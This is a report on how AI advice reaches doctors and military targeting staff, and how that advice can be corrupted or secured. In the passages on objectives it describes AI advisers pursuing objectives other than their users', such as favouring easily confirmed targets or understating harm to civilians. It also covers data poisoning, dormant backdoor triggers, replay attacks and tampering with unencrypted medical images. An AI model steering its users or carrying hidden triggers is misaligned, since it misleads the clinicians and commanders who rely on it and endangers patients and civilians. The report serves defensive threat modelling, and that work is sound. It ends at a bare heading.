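# Securing clinical and military decisions made with AI advice

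## How AI advice reaches doctors and commanders, and where it can be corrupted

An AI adviser is an AI system that recommends, ranks or assesses while a person makes the decision. Examples include a program that circles a possible tumour on a scan and one that ranks buildings as targets for an air strike. The term excludes weapons that pick and attack targets without a person. Medical writers usually speak of clinical decision support and military writers of AI decision support systems, but both work in much the same way. The system takes in data and shows advice on a screen, and a doctor or an officer decides whether to act on it. Securing these decisions means preventing bad advice, whether planted or accidental, from leading to a wrong treatment or a wrong strike. Most of the controlled experiments on how people use such advice come from medicine, although the opponents with a reason to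 tamper with it are mostly found in war.

### In hospitals

The oldest and most familiar AI advice comes from software that reads images. In the UK, 75% of radiology departments used AI in 2025, up from 69% a year earlier, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*, and 58% used it to point out features on scans. Among cancer centres, 81% use software that outlines the tumour and the healthy organs around it before radiotherapy, and an oncologist then checks the outline. Every department head answered the survey, so the count of departments is reliable, but it doesn't measure how many scans involve AI, because a department that uses AI on one kind of X-ray counts the same as one that uses it on everything.

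Risk alerts are a less visible form of AI advice. A predictive model runs inside the electronic health record and alerts staff when a patient may be developing a condition such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the United States, 71% of hospitals used predictive models in 2024, up from 66% in 2023, according to the health department's office for technology policy (ASTP, 2025).

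Language models that answer clinical questions have spread much faster than either. The most popular in the United States is OpenEvidence, a free service that answers from the medical literature. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that OpenEvidence's monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and that just over half of the questions concerned decisions about patients. Citing the same study, *OpenEvidence* (2026), on the medical blog IA médicale, adds that a third of all questions were about treatment and that 35% to 88% of questions, depending on the specialty, fell outside the asking doctor's own field. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, but this matters less than it might because the study measured use, not whether the answers were right.

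In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 72% of US physicians said they used at least one AI application at work. (The association's headline figure of 81% includes 9% who were unsure what their practice offered.) The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, while only 17% used AI to help with diagnosis.

### In headquarters

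The best-documented source of military AI advice is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. It grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project to bring AI to the armed forces. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a map-based screen that combines satellite pictures, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fed it from 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models search the pictures and draw a yellow box around anything that resembles a target. In the same program, the user can select a box, compare the aircraft or missiles within reach by time, distance and fuel, order the strike, and watch the result.

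Language models sit on top of this, and analysts use them to ask questions in ordinary English, get possible courses of action, and look for patterns across thousands of detections. CSIS reports that Anthropic's Claude filled that role until 2026, when the Pentagon fell out with the company over limits on the model's use and told its contractors to remove it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, conceded that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that replacing a model on classified networks takes a lot of work. The model can therefore change while the interface analysts see stays the same.

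Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Marine Corps extended its licences to the whole service on October 1, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026). In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), the Pentagon's AI chief says Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. Analysts no longer have to carry printouts from one terminal to another, but they also have fewer chances to notice that one system is wrong, and a corrupted feed in a shared system reaches all its users at once.

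The case for these systems rests mostly on speed and manpower. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that an Army corps using Maven did with 20 people the targeting work that took 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It also lists Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Chinese experiments as similar systems. In the 2026 war with Iran, Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, by the Pentagon's account in Harper's article. None of these figures includes mistakes. CSIS asserts that the speed does not reduce rigour, but gives no error rate. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the casualty-recording group Airwars, examined early use in Somalia. It found no evidence that AI had reduced harm, and reported that harm to civilians rose. A rise during the same period does not prove that the software caused it. Still, those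 who say faster targeting is also more accurate need to show it, and the public figures are not enough to do so.

### Two decisions, followed from start to finish

The decision path is the sequence from raw data, through the AI adviser and its display, to the human decision and the action. A channel is any link in that path that carries data or advice, such as an image archive, a message feed or a screen. Two hypothetical but ordinary cases show how many links there are.

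When a patient's chest X-ray looks suspicious, the British health service's standard for lung cancer calls for a CT scan, a detailed three-dimensional X-ray, within 72 hours, according to Clinical Services Journal's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*. The scanner produces a stack of images and attaches the patient's identity and the time. The hospital network sends the file to an archive, and a copy goes on to detection software, which marks a small growth in the right lung and puts a score beside it. A radiologist opens the scan, sees the mark, and writes a report. The radiologist may work elsewhere. Clinical directors estimate in the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* that outside companies report about 28% of the country's CT scans. An oncologist reads the report, asks a language model which treatments suit a patient with this tumour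 and weak kidneys, and decides on radiotherapy. Another program outlines the tumour, the oncologist corrects the outline, and a machine delivers the dose. Three AI programs have contributed to this treatment, and the second and third relied on the output of earlier steps.

The military case starts with a satellite photograph of a wooded site. A ground station passes the file, with its coordinates and time, into a platform like Maven, where image-recognition software labels four shapes under the trees as military vehicles. From here the case follows a worked example in Rosen and Anderson-Samways's policy memo, *AI Decision Support Systems*. AI agents combine the picture with intercepted calls between enemy commanders and social media posts by people nearby who have noticed military traffic. An analyst receives a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate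 of harm to nearby civilians. The analyst accepts the labels and nominates the site, which means proposing it for the prioritised list that planners use to draw up air strikes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain that developing and nominating targets takes about 24 hours of the 72-hour American cycle. Planners then match the site to a weapon and an aircraft, and a commander, with a military lawyer available to advise, approves or refuses the strike.

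Something can go wrong at every step of both paths. The entries below are illustrations, not actual incidents. They mix accidents with attacks because the doctor or commander at the end of each path encounters them mixed together.

| Step | Chest scan | Satellite image |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | A technician files the scan under another patient's name | The enemy parks inflatable decoys under the trees |
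| Channel to the adviser | An intruder edits the images on their way to the archive | A feed delivers last month's picture with today's date |
| AI adviser | The model misses a kind of growth that was rare in its training data | A trigger that somebody hid in the model in training turns a bus into a missile launcher |
| Display | The viewer leaves out the warning that the score is uncertain | The map draws the box over the building next door |
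| Human decision | A radiologist who is forty scans behind accepts the mark | An analyst counts three agreeing reports as three sources, though all rest on one picture |
| Action | The treatment machine loads an earlier plan | A planner works from an old list of protected sites |

### Four kinds of bad advice

An AI system might mark a lung scan incorrectly, or identify a farmer's vehicles under trees as military. The doctor or commander can't tell from the screen what caused the error, but which safeguard would have helped depends on the cause.

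The simplest cause of wrong advice is model error, when the model gets a case wrong even though nobody interfered and the data was current. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the standard example of software that learned to find tanks in European or winter scenes and then has to find them in a desert. They warn that confidence scores are a poor safeguard, because image classifiers can report a wrong answer with high confidence. High exam scores are also a poor guide to performance on harder questions. Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026), relaying NBC News, describes an unpublished test from December 2025 in which OpenEvidence answered fewer than 45% of the harder medical questions correctly, despite a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam. The product has very likely changed since then.

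Outdated data can produce advice that would have been right earlier but is wrong now. The oncologist's language model may use a kidney test that predates the patient's last illness. In air planning, staffs have long kept target lists in spreadsheets and slides, with different copies at different commands. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that if new information moves a site from the target list to the no-strike list, someone with an older copy can still send an aircraft to it. The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, raised public questions about the age of target data. A shared system such as Maven should reduce the danger of conflicting copies because everyone sees the same entry, but that entry will be out of date for everyone if nobody updates it.

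Tampering from outside differs from accidental error because an opponent chooses where the error falls. Rosen and Anderson-Samways name three routes: corrupting the data from which the model learns, feeding it false sensor readings during an operation, and hiding a behaviour in the model that stays dormant through testing until a trigger appears. They say researchers have observed such failures in experiments, and infer that military systems could suffer them. The inference seems fair for an army at war with a capable state, and weaker for an average hospital. In either setting, tampering undermines the reassurance that accuracy figures usually give. A model that is right on 99 scans in 100 has about a one in a hundred chance of accidental error on each scan, but that average is almost no guide to the risk when an intruder wants one particular patient misdiagnosed or one particular convoy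 overlooked.

An AI adviser may also have an objective that conflicts with the user's. This objective can be whatever its training happened to reward, and need not resemble a human wish. Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine a targeting model that was rewarded for confirmed targets and so favours ones that are easy to confirm over ones that are important, or a model that gives low estimates of civilian harm because officers with a mission to complete preferred them. The objective can also be the supplier's. Boing Boing notes that advertising from drug and device companies pays for OpenEvidence, which gives the company a motive to please advertisers. This is not evidence that any answer has favoured an advertiser, but a doctor who asks which drug to prescribe has reason to know about the funding.

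Steering means moving a person or a model towards a chosen conclusion through selective, false or persuasive input while hiding the aim. An adviser can do this, as can the people behind it. Steering can work with true statements alone. An answer that accurately describes the benefits of one treatment but omits the cheaper alternative contains no error for a fact-checker to find. Researchers have tried covert steering on physicians in a trial. Outsiders can steer both the user and the model, for instance by planting text where the model will read it.

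These causes call for different protections. Integrity means that nobody has altered data or advice without authority. Provenance is a record of where data came from and what people and programs did to it. If the hospital seals each scan with a cryptographic code as it leaves the scanner, the intruder's edit breaks the seal and an integrity check exposes it. Last month's satellite picture would pass the same check because it is intact, but a trustworthy record of when the satellite took it would show that it was out of date. Neither protection helps with the model that never learned to recognise a farmer's trucks, or with the slanted answer about drugs, because in those cases the files are intact and their recorded history is accurate.

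That leaves verification, which means checking a recommendation against evidence that does not depend on the adviser that gave it. For example, a second radiologist might read the scan before seeing the software's mark, or an analyst might ask for new drone footage of the woods. Asking the same model again, even in different words, is not verification. Verification can in principle catch all four kinds of bad advice, so it matters a great deal whether the person who receives the advice has the time and means to check it.

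### Authority to decide and ability to check

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." Hospitals give the same assurance about treatment. Cooper's assurance matters because it settles who has the authority to order a strike and who answers for it. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report for the International Committee of the Red Cross, opens with the committee's view that under the laws of war such responsibility cannot pass to a machine. The committee adds that a user of a complex system may be willing but unable to examine its output, and may end up as a "rubber stamp".

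A person can have the final word on a decision without catching the AI's errors. If an adviser is wrong in 5 cases out of 100 and the reviewer catches 3 of those errors, 2 wrong decisions go through. If the reviewer catches none, all 5 go through. The reviewer has the final word and signs the same form in both situations, so a rule about who decides can't distinguish them. Doing so requires counting how many errors reviewers catch.

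There are reasons to expect the number to be low in some settings. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite evidence against it, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco regard it as well documented, and they describe a form that grows as the system improves, in which officers may stop cross-checking because they assume the software has already done it. The ICRC warns that when one program merges several analyses that used to pass through several people, the user may only be able to trust the whole or reject it. The system has also narrowed the options before the human sees them, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out, so an officer weighing the first three sites on the ranked list never considers a site that the software left off.

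Speed is the other reason. Striking 13,000 targets in 38 days means striking about 342 a day, or one every four minutes around the clock. Reviewers could have had more than four minutes for each, because many teams work in parallel and staffs prepare some targets long in advance. But any promise of careful review has to cover that volume, and the Pentagon has not published how long reviewers spent or how many recommendations they rejected. A doctor with a question outside their specialty may have plenty of time but still lack the knowledge to see that the answer is wrong.

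Researchers in medicine have at least tried to measure how well people and AI perform together. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and found that 121 reported favourable results. It cautions against treating this as a measure of how well such teams work, since the studies differed widely and many took place under controlled conditions. Only 4 of the 26 studies on choosing or planning treatment judged success by what happened to patients.

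In the British trial of chest X-ray software, radiologists had the final decision and sometimes set aside AI advice that was right. According to the Clinical Services Journal, some patients who turned out to have cancer had X-rays that the AI had flagged and the radiologist had not. These patients waited a median of 106 days for their diagnosis, significantly longer than patients on whom the two agreed, and the researchers think some could have been diagnosed earlier.

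## Deciding which attackers and weak points matter most

A hospital or military headquarters can't guard every scan, login and software update equally well, so it has to choose which to protect most. The usual tool is a threat model, a written list of who might corrupt the advice, what access they have, what they would gain, and how anyone would notice. Detection deserves as much work as the rest because it determines how long an attack can continue.

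In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) present a threat model for hospitals with eight attack scenarios. The main attacker they consider is an insider, such as a radiology technician, records clerk or research coordinator, who can add or change data as part of the job but has no access to the model's code or the computers that train it. In one scenario, the insider uses access to the image archive to make a pneumonia detector miss the disease in certain groups of patients. The researchers estimate that a hospital would take 6 to 12 months to notice, because the errors would resemble existing biases in medicine and privacy rules make it hard to compare patients across hospitals.

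All eight scenarios are projections. The researchers rate their confidence as medium for five and low for three. The detection times are probably the least reliable numbers, since they don't come from records of how long real attacks took to detect.

### What different attackers want

An insider may manipulate a system without wanting to hurt anyone. Another of the eight scenarios concerns a program that schedules operating rooms and learns from staff feedback. An insider gives it false feedback until it assigns certain surgeons the better slots. The gain and the harm are both small, but colleagues would take months to distinguish the pattern from a quirk of the software. The military counterpart is an analyst or contractor who can edit a target entry and has a grudge, a debt or a foreign handler.

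Criminals who break into hospitals mostly want a ransom, so they lock the records and demand payment. Quietly changing the AI's advice earns them less. It could still make money through fraud or extortion, though both are guesses about what criminals might do. In a fraud, the altered software could recommend tests that a crooked clinic then bills for. In extortion, criminals could claim to have altered some of last month's scans and charge for a list of which ones. Even if the claim were false, a hospital that couldn't prove its scans were intact would have to recheck them all.

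People who want a particular answer about themselves have the easiest access to an AI adviser, because it often relies on what they report. A patient who wants a strong painkiller can exaggerate the pain, and software that writes up the appointment will enter the exaggeration in the record. Abtahi and colleagues imagine a large version in which a group spends $50,000 to $200,000 sending fake patients with scripted histories to many clinics, until the false records mislead every program that reads them. They know of no precedent and rate the scenario as low-confidence. In war, a convoy commander wants to be mistaken for a farmer, and an informant may want a rival's house on the target list. Detecting such people requires evidence they didn't supply.

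Unlike the other attackers, commercial interests can pay the company that owns the AI adviser, so they may not need to break in or lie to anyone.

### The Practice Fusion case

Practice Fusion gave doctors a free electronic health record, the software in which they keep patients' notes and write prescriptions. Drug companies, including OxyContin's maker, Purdue Pharma, paid it to create alerts that appeared during appointments. The U.S. Department of Justice confirmed Purdue's role in November 2020 in *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies*. Purdue's alert used fixed rules rather than machine learning, but it reached doctors at the same point in their decisions as advice from an AI would.

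Practice Fusion admitted the details in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020). Talks began in autumn 2013 and at first included a tool to screen patients for their risk of abusing opioids. The companies dropped that idea and developed an alert to sell more extended-release opioids, highly addictive drugs meant for severe, constant pain that other treatments can't control. By March 2015 Purdue had told Practice Fusion that the average dose of its leading product was falling because doctors had become wary. Practice Fusion's staff calculated that an alert could counter this by adding 2,777 patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in opioid revenue, a return of about six to eight times the cost. One employee told colleagues, "Don't include the ROI in the proposal"; they would explain the return on investment in person. Another wrote that the goal was to "sell it as a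 study".

The $959,700 contract took effect on March 1, 2016. Both companies promised in it to follow national guidelines and not to encourage the use of any Purdue product. Two weeks later, the US Centers for Disease Control published a guideline advising doctors to prefer non-opioid treatments for chronic pain and to start with short-acting opioids when they did use opioids. Staff at both companies read the guideline and left its advice out of the alert. Purdue's marketing staff proposed edits. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience treating pain, approved adding extended-release opioids to the treatment options.

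The alert went live on July 6, 2016, and worked in three steps:

1. It prompted the doctor to record a pain score from zero to ten.
2. If a patient had scored four or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, it suggested a questionnaire about how bad the pain was and how it affected the patient's life.
3. It asked for a follow-up plan and offered a menu of nine entries. "Opioid Therapy (short-acting, long-acting/extended release)" appeared there on equal terms with physical therapy and ordinary painkillers, even for patients who had never taken an opioid.

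The menu didn't name a brand. Purdue had told Practice Fusion that it held 83% of the market for branded extended-release opioids, so it didn't need the menu to name one. Every entry was a real option, and a doctor looking for a false statement wouldn't have found one. The software steered doctors, in the sense used earlier, through which questions it displayed, when it displayed them, and which treatments it presented as equals.

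By the end of November 2016, the alert had appeared in 21 million visits to 97,000 clinicians. At a meeting that December, Practice Fusion told Purdue that prescriptions were shifting towards extended-release opioids. It also showed that these drugs had the worst results of the treatments it compared, with pain falling in only 39% of patients. The comparison is weak evidence about the drugs, because the patients who received them may have been in worse pain to begin with, but both companies continued the program after seeing it. A Purdue lawyer considered pausing the program, but it ran until spring 2019, by which time the alert had fired about 230 million times.

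The harm done by the alert is harder to measure. Practice Fusion admitted that the alert led to additional prescriptions, and that clinicians who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who didn't. But the alert was designed for patients in pain, and doctors who see many such patients would prescribe more opioids anyway, so the difference between the two groups doesn't measure the alert's effect.

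On January 27, 2020, Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. This included a criminal fine of $25.4 million and forfeiture of nearly $1 million. The other $118.6 million settled civil claims, including claims that the company took kickbacks for thirteen more sponsored alerts and cheated in the certification of its software. Those civil claims remain allegations, except for the conduct the company admitted in the criminal case. Prosecutors also required the company to get an independent body's approval for any future sponsored alert and to put its internal documents online. More than 400 are available, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Public Repository of Documents Relating to Practice Fusion, Inc.'s Resolution* (2020).

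Prosecutors alleged that Practice Fusion, the health record company, had failed to replace its overseer after the overseer resigned, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations* (March 2022). The company denied breaking the agreement, paid $200,000 and accepted eleven more weeks of supervision. On April 28, 2026, a court sentenced Purdue to more than $5 billion in criminal penalties for a much wider set of crimes, which included the payments to Practice Fusion, according to HHS OIG's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies* (2026).

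The US attorney for Vermont said her office's investigators discovered the scheme, Courthouse News reported. Practice Fusion did not volunteer it, even after prosecutors demanded documents about Purdue, according to the company's agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice. The evidence consisted of emails, slides and contracts that doctors would never see. The alert would have passed an integrity check because the people who changed it were authorized to do so. Possible attackers therefore include the software's owner and whoever pays the owner. A buyer can ask who funded each piece of advice, who edited it, and which guideline it follows.

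### Corrupting data as a military strategy

In *The Data Is the Target*, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue that once armies rely on AI to analyse large amounts of data, corrupting that data becomes a military strategy. They list the United States (with Maven), Russia, China and Israel as already relying on AI in this way. Even Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find American bases.

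Shooting down a satellite is expensive, and the victim knows at once. Corrupting the conclusions an opponent draws from the satellite's pictures may cost much less, and the opponent may go on trusting them. Bresnick and Probasco add that the consequences for civilian users of data could be profound, presumably because armies and civilians use many of the same sources.

Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) urges the United States to covertly corrupt adversaries' training data. This is a proposal, not evidence of an operation, but American planners can assume that their counterparts have had the same idea. Generative AI would add to the available methods. A contribution to Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) points out that it can produce false material that confuses an enemy's tracking software, as well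 as fakes that deceive people. Public sources are the most exposed. An article in War on the Rocks describes military planners as increasingly dependent on social media and online news, which AI agents can flood with invented content.

Officials expect such attacks. In Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, says his staff have made fakes that outsiders probably couldn't have recognised. An unnamed counter-intelligence official says that "AI has made deception scalable". Bradley also says the government is working to protect its data sets against attacks by AI agents "that are coming". These officials presumably see classified reports, but they also have budgets to defend, and Bradley's warning about data sets is a forecast.

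The documented cases are simpler. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) recalls making a fake radio call from a command post at Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, on the night of January 5, 2025, because the Ukrainians knew that Russian forces were listening. The call was meant to deceive people, but if the listeners had used software to transcribe and summarise what they intercepted, the false information would have entered the software without any hacking. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite only experiments for poisoned training data and hidden triggers in military AI advisers. The lack of a public case may mean that such attacks are rare, or that successful attackers keep quiet and their victims don't know they were attacked.

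### Scoring the links

A threat model becomes useful for setting priorities once somebody puts numbers in it. One simple method multiplies four estimates for each link in the decision path:

> score = ease of access × chance of going unnoticed × decisions affected × harm per decision

Ease of access is the probability that a determined attacker could carry out the attack. The chance of going unnoticed is the probability that nobody catches the attack before someone acts on the advice. Harm runs from 1 to 10, where 10 means a probable death. The number of decisions is 1 for an attack on one patient. The figures below are illustrative guesses, and a real team would debate its own.

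| Link in the chest scan's path | Access | Unnoticed | Harm | Score, one patient | Decisions, wide attack | Score, wide attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data: a technician swaps the patient's name | 50% | 20% | 10 | 1.0 | 5 | 5 |
| Channel: an intruder edits the scan on its way to the archive | 20% | 80% | 10 | 1.6 | 50 | 80 |
| Detection model: someone at the supplier hides a backdoor | 1% | 90% | 5 | 0.045 | 12,000 | 540 |
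| Display: an altered viewer drops the warning about uncertainty | 5% | 60% | 1 | 0.03 | 1,000 | 30 |
| Radiologist: a caller posing as a colleague explains the growth away | 5% | 30% | 10 | 0.15 | 5 | 0.75 |
| Treatment adviser: a sponsor slants the answers | 10% | 90% | 1 | 0.09 | 12,000 | 1,080 |
| Treatment machine: someone loads a false plan | 5% | 20% | 10 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |

The figure of 12,000 is based on a thousand hospitals sharing the model and each making one bad decision a month for a year. A year may be too short, since Abtahi and colleagues expect an attack through a supplier to stay hidden longer.

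If the concern is an attack on one patient, such as a politician or a trial witness, the edited scan and the swapped name rank highest. The backdoor hardly matters, because few people would corrupt a supplier to reach someone they could reach through the local archive. For a model that serves a thousand hospitals, the order almost reverses. The slanted treatment answer does a tenth as much harm per decision as the edited scan, but it scores more than ten times as high because it affects so many more decisions. The table uses actual counts to capture this difference. Many risk registers rate everything from 1 to 5, and on that scale 12,000 decisions would count for only five times as much as one.

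Small differences in the scores mean nothing when the inputs are guesses. The gap between 1,080 and 540 could easily close. Even some of the larger gaps could reverse if one guess is wrong. If corrupting the supplier is ten times harder than the table assumes, the backdoor's score falls to 54, below the edited scans. A team whose ranking depends on one number like this should find out more about that number.

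| Link in the satellite image's path | Access | Unnoticed | Harm | Score, one site | Decisions, wide attack | Score, wide attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data: the enemy sets out decoys | 90% | 40% | 1 | 0.36 | 100 | 36 |
| Raw data: false posts report military traffic | 90% | 5% | 10 | 0.45 | 20 | 9 |
| Channel: an intruder puts an old picture in the feed | 5% | 50% | 10 | 0.25 | 200 | 50 |
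| Recognition model: a hidden backdoor mislabels vehicles | 1% | 80% | 10 | 0.08 | 1,300 | 104 |
| Display: an altered map moves the box to another building | 2% | 40% | 10 | 0.08 | 300 | 24 |
| Analyst: an insider nominates a site on false grounds | 2% | 20% | 10 | 0.04 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Action: someone deletes an entry from the list of protected sites | 3% | 50% | 10 | 0.15 | 20 | 3 |

The figure of 1,300 used here is a tenth of the 13,000 targets that American forces struck in Iran. False posts and decoys, which require no break-in, are the leading threats to a single site, while attacks on the model and the shared picture feed are the leading threats to a whole campaign.

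The method scores each link as if the attacker would use only that one, a weakness that matters more in war than in medicine. An enemy who sets out decoys can also write the posts about military traffic, and an analyst who sees the two agree will be less suspicious of either. A planning team should therefore also score combinations of links, starting with those a single attacker could easily arrange.

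### Why past error rates are a poor guide

Records of past mistakes can help fill in such a table for accidents, but not for attacks. If a model makes no serious error on 10,000 test scans, a standard statistical rule puts its true rate of serious errors below about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. The rule assumes that the next scan comes from the same mix of cases as the test scans. An attacker who puts a hidden trigger on a chosen patient's scan breaks that assumption, because none of the test scans carried the trigger.

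A long period without tampering misleads in a similar way. From ten such years, a hospital can learn something about opportunists, but almost nothing about a hostile state that is saving its access for a war. Attackers also react to defences. Once the hospital seals its scans so that edits show, an intruder who wants to harm one patient will look at the next easiest route, which in the table is the swapped name. The hospital therefore needs to redo the scores after each new safeguard, and also when it changes supplier, admits a prominent patient or its country goes to war.

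If a system's owner is corrupt, error records may not help. A log of malfunctions in Practice Fusion's alert could have been empty, because the software was doing what its designers wanted.

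## Protecting the data going into the adviser and the advice coming out

In the scoring table for the chest scan, editing the scan on its way to the archive ranked highest among attacks on a single patient. Someone who controls that link can change the scan before a radiologist or any software sees it. Cryptography lets the receiver detect that a file was altered, though it doesn't stop an intruder from altering it. Medical standards have described most of the methods for decades, but few operators had enabled them in the hospital systems that researchers have managed to examine.

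### Sealing one test result

Suppose a laboratory sends the result "patient 4417, kidney function 32" to a hospital's records, where an oncologist's language model will read it. A score of 32 means weak kidneys, which rules out some cancer drugs. An intruder wants to change the 32 to a healthy 92.

The hospital's computer first has to verify that a message comes from the laboratory, and a name isn't enough because anyone can type one. The laboratory's computer therefore holds a private key, a long secret number that never leaves the machine, and publishes a matching public key. A certificate from an authority that the hospital trusts confirms that the public key belongs to the laboratory. The hospital sends a random number, the laboratory's computer transforms it with the private key, and the hospital uses the public key to check that the result was produced with the matching private key.

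Sealing the data starts with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. A toy hash might add up the digits in a message. The original message gives 4+4+1+7+3+2 = 21 and the altered one gives 27, which reveals the change, but the toy would miss an intruder changing 32 to 23. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 mix the contents so thoroughly that changing one character gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one.

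A hash alone can't expose tampering by an intruder who can edit both the message and the hash. So the laboratory's computer combines the hash with its private key to make a digital signature. The hospital recomputes the hash from the message it received and uses the laboratory's public key to check that the signature matches. An edited message fails this check, and the intruder can't make a new signature without the private key. The instrument should sign each result immediately, because a later signature would also cover any edits made in the meantime.

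Encryption scrambles the message so outsiders can't read it in transit. The usual method, TLS, also detects changes made along the way. TLS doesn't protect the message after it arrives, so an intruder inside the archive can still edit the stored copy, and only the signature would reveal the edit.

All this depends on the receiving program checking the signature. Even then, an intruder can carry out a replay attack by saving an old message, with its genuine signature, and sending it again in place of a new one. For example, if the patient's kidney function was 92 two years ago, the intruder could send that result today. To prevent this, the laboratory has to include the time and the order number in what it signs, and the hospital has to reject any result that is too old or answers an order it has already closed. Someone who steals the laboratory's key could also backdate a message, so some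 systems use a time-stamping service, an outside party that signs the hash together with the current time. Programs that legitimately change a file later, for instance by compressing it, can add their own signed entries, which make up the file's provenance.

### What hospitals have switched on

DICOM, the standard for medical images, covers both the file format and how machines exchange the files. It has supported TLS since 1999, but DICOM's *Security* explains that the standard "merely facilitates the use of encryption but does not mandate it", so manufacturers and hospitals decide whether to encrypt.

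Signatures are optional too. The current edition, DICOM (2026), describes how to hash parts of a file and sign the hash, but its basic method doesn't specify which parts. If the signature on the chest scan covers only the pixels, someone can put another patient's name on the file and the signature will still be valid. According to DICOM (2024), service or installation engineers typically load the scanner's private key, so the hospital has to trust them too.

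The DICOM standard still permits the old hash functions MD5 and SHA-1, although researchers have produced pairs of different files with the same hash for each. The risk to scans is limited because a forger has to prepare both files, and nobody has shown a practical way to make a file that matches the hash of a scan someone else's machine has already signed. *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security*, a draft by Zhang, Ge and colleagues, would add modern replacements. According to the draft, the date inside a DICOM signature is not a certified time-stamp, so a hospital that wants protection against backdating needs to add the optional certified time-stamp as well.

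Laboratory results, orders and drug doses mostly travel as HL7 version 2 messages, a plain-text format from 1987 with almost no built-in security. FHIR, its web-based successor, can use ordinary web security, but the standard doesn't require it.

Brüggemann, Schmidt and colleagues scanned the internet in October 2025 for systems that answered in any of these formats, to find out what operators use (*Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale*, 2026).

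| | DICOM | HL7 version 2 | FHIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption in the standard | Optional | None | Recommended |
| Exposed systems with TLS | 4.6% | 0.2% | 33.4% |
| Login in the standard | Optional | Optional, from version 2.6 | Recommended |
| What the scan found | 1,780 services gave patient data to a stranger | None of 917 used a real login | 242 services gave patient data without a login |

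HL7 worries the researchers most because its main job is to write to records. An outsider can't easily use it to read a patient's file, but might be able to send a false kidney result. The researchers assume that nearly all the HL7 systems they found would accept such a message, but for good ethical reasons they didn't test this. Attackers may not have noticed this possibility yet. A dummy server that the team ran for nine months received 3,425 DICOM requests and none in HL7 or FHIR, but this is weak evidence because it comes from a single server that didn't appear to belong to a hospital.

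The percentages describe systems left open to the internet, probably the worst-run ones, so they don't describe hospitals in general. When Brüggemann and colleagues warned the operators, 13 of the 26 who replied said their system was a honeypot, a fake server set up to attract hackers. Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, tried to remove honeypots and similar noise from their own internet scan for DICOM services, which cut the apparent number of exposed services by 39%. That left 3,979 services that used no encryption and accepted connections from anyone. DICOM includes a command for storing files, so an attacker could plant a false medical image on a server that doesn't restrict that command. About half of the services showed no sign of maintenance over five months.

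Internet scans don't reach a hospital's internal network. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues tested one for *CT-GAN* (2019), with the hospital's permission. One evening they waited for the cleaners to open the doors, then took 30 seconds to connect a pocket-sized computer to the cable between a CT scanner and the archive. When they scanned a medical dummy, they could read and change the images because the hospital sent them unencrypted. The archive's supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, said its customers don't encrypt this traffic because "it is not common practice". The team had never seen DICOM signatures in use either. This evidence comes from one hospital and one supplier several years ago, but the newer internet scans give no reason to think that practice has changed much.

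There are legitimate reasons for the reluctance. Old scanners may not support encryption. Certificates also expire, and Brüggemann and colleagues point out that an expired certificate can cut the connection between two medical devices during a patient's treatment. They conclude that encryption inside the hospital may not be worth that risk. The argument is weaker against signatures, because a viewer can still show a scan whose signature fails, along with a warning, whereas a failed encrypted connection delivers no scan.

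### Whether people and AI can see the difference

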